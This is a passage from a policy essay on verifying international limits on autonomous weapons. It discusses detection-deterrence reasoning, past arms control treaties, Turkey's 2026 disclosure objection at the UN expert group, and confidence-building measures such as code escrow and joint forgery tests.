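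They add that verification needn't be perfect, as long as it makes cheating risky enough. If secret cheating brings a gain g, and getting caught brings a loss c, a state can expect to lose by cheating when the chance of detection is greater than g/c. If the loss is ten times the gain, a detection rate just above 10% is enough. Cheating is harder to deter with autonomous weapons because the gain could be large, especially when the enemy is jamming radio links, and the loss from getting caught may be small for a state already at war.

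In interviews for *Towards multilateral policy on autonomous weapon systems* (2025), by the Stockholm peace research institute SIPRI, some participants reported that states did not want to restrain themselves more than their adversaries. SIPRI links this attitude to withdrawals from the treaty banning anti-personnel mines. Estonia, Finland, Latvia, Lithuania, Poland and Ukraine all cited security concerns when they announced that they were leaving. Better inspections wouldn't have kept them in, because they feared Russia, which had never joined, and verification only addresses secret cheating by members.

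Küsters and Conradie point out that a state must avoid unlawful civilian deaths whatever its enemy does, and that mistaken strikes waste weapons and lose allies. They therefore don't conclude that democracies should drop their own limits until rivals accept verification. Their two arguments for human control are separate, and only the strategic one depends on inspection.

Others point to bans that have worked without inspectors. In 1995 states agreed to prohibit laser weapons specifically designed to blind people permanently, in a protocol to the same UN convention that now hosts the talks on autonomous weapons. A Chinese company had already offered one such weapon for export, and the US Army was developing another. Gubrud and Altmann list this ban, along with the 1899 ban on bullets that expand in the body, among several that states regularly respect even though the treaties contain no compliance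 measures.

Both bans asked armies to give up little. Soldiers had other ways to disable an enemy, and the laser protocol allows range-finders and other lasers that may blind someone incidentally. A breach would also leave evidence, because an eye doctor can recognise laser injuries and would notice a sudden run of them. Cheating therefore offered a small gain and carried a fairly good chance of detection, even without inspectors. An autonomous weapon offers a bigger gain, and it causes the same injuries as a weapon that an operator controls.

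A state may cheat on a treaty without formal verification when the gain looks larger. The Biological Weapons Convention has no formal verification system, and the Soviet Union, which helped to draft it, secretly ran a very large biological weapons programme for years after joining.

Wan, Tefera and colleagues, in *What 80 Years of Arms Control Teaches Us About Military AI* (2026), studied 128 arms control agreements dating from 1817 to 2021 and found that nearly 40% had no oversight. States made 17 new agreements with independent verification in the 1990s and none in the 2000s, and New START expired in February 2026 without a successor. These figures do not measure how often states complied with their agreements.

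Wan and colleagues still see value in a treaty that the largest military powers reject. They argue that the 2008 ban on cluster munitions has damaged the reputation of countries that use them, although Russia and Ukraine have both used them. Private groups can help enforce such a ban. Gubrud and Altmann describe the campaigner-run Landmine and Cluster Munition Monitor as the treaties' de facto verification system. Its researchers can photograph an unexploded bomblet in a field, but a photograph of a crashed drone won't show whether an operator approved its last attack.

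The ICRC's proposed restrictions on using autonomous weapons against people and against objects that are not military by nature could make breaches easier to see. Under these restrictions, a strike on a bus or a group of soldiers would have to be a person's choice or an accident, so investigators could ask the state to show who chose the target. Under a rule that required only "context-appropriate" control, the target alone would not give them grounds to ask, because almost any target could be consistent with the rule.

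### Turkey's objection to disclosure

Some governments don't want to disclose how their weapons work. On 4 September 2026, shortly before the UN expert group adopted its report, Turkey said that nothing in the text should be read as requiring states to share "proprietary technologies, source code or training data sets". The UN transcript records no objection from the chair or other delegations at that point. Turkey exports armed drones, and a rival with their source code could copy the drones or learn how to deceive them.

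This part of the statement would allow Gubrud and Altmann's scheme, which needs neither source code nor training data, but it would prevent the kind of audit the chip proposal describes if the auditor needed the original code. A bigger obstacle is that Turkey doesn't read the report as requiring constant direct control over a weapon, and that Russia left the form of control to each state, according to the United Nations transcript of a later meeting. If no rule requires a person to approve each attack, a record showing that nobody did so doesn't prove a breach.

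### Smaller steps

A treaty with inspectors is a long way off. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’* that the Geneva talks will continue until 2028 without a mandate to negotiate one. In the meantime, states could try confidence-building measures, which reduce suspicion without proving compliance. GIGA, a research institute in Hamburg, calls existing voluntary measures clearly insufficient without treaty obligations and verification. They are indeed no substitute for a treaty, but some could produce evidence that a treaty would later need.

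The easiest step is for states to exchange information about their legal weapons reviews. The December 2025 draft by the GGE on LAWS encourages states to share "relevant practices" voluntarily, subject to national security and commercial secrecy. This could help the many states that have no review procedure. But a rival would learn which questions the lawyers ask but not what they found about a particular munition, so it would receive only another assurance about process.

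Limits on where states deploy weapons are easier to check. Two neighbours could agree to keep loitering munitions 50 kilometres from their border, or to launch none near fishing ports. A satellite picture of launchers in the wrong place, or wreckage outside the permitted area, would be evidence of a breach whatever mode the munition was in. The December draft's limits on duration and number of engagements are harder to check from outside, because an observer would have to know when each munition took off and which attacks it had made.

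European states have long exchanged photographs and basic data on major weapons, such as the calibre of a tank's gun, under a set of confidence-building measures called the Vienna Document. Altmann would extend this to remotely controlled weapons and add observers at manoeuvres and inspections of bases. Observers could see how many operators a unit trains with for each hundred drones, which would later help in checking whether the number of approvals the unit claimed was plausible.

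States could also report targeting errors caused by AI to each other and cooperate in finding the reasons, as Küsters and Conradie propose. Their model is the 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement, under which the American and Soviet navies reported dangerous encounters to each other. The naval agreement had the advantage that both crews had usually seen the same near-collision. After an error by an autonomous weapon, the victim sees the damage, but only the owner can examine the cause. A hotline could still help in the first hour, when a government that has lost a patrol boat needs to decide whether the attack was deliberate.

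Küsters and Conradie also suggest publishing the results of standard tests of how military AI models behave in a crisis, and building a common layer of restrictions into weapons for an international body to audit. They admit that a state could stage the tests or disable the restrictions after the audit. Their other suggestion is to track advanced chips, which can reveal how much computing power a state has for training large models, but not whether a small processor in a munition waits for an operator.

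One of Altmann's suggestions needs no treaty. An armed force could deposit its codes with a trusted intermediary, such as a neutral state. If a neighbour accused the force of letting a drone attack by itself, the force could release the video and ask the intermediary to confirm that it was the original. This would rebut a charge that someone had edited the video afterwards. It would do less against a charge of forgery at the source, so the force would also need to let the intermediary inspect its consoles.

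Joint tests could show how easy such a forgery would be. Altmann's models include the UK–Norway Initiative, in which the two countries practised checking the dismantlement of a nuclear warhead without revealing its design. Norway, which has no nuclear weapons, played the state that owned the warhead, the British played the inspectors, and a harmless radioactive source stood in for the warhead. Two allies could test glass boxes in the same way with unarmed drones. One side would run a hundred mock attacks, some without an operator, and try to hide those by forging or omitting records. The other would try to find them using only the codes, the records it was allowed to request, and what it could observe from outside. The number of hidden attacks it missed would be the first real measurement of how well the scheme works.
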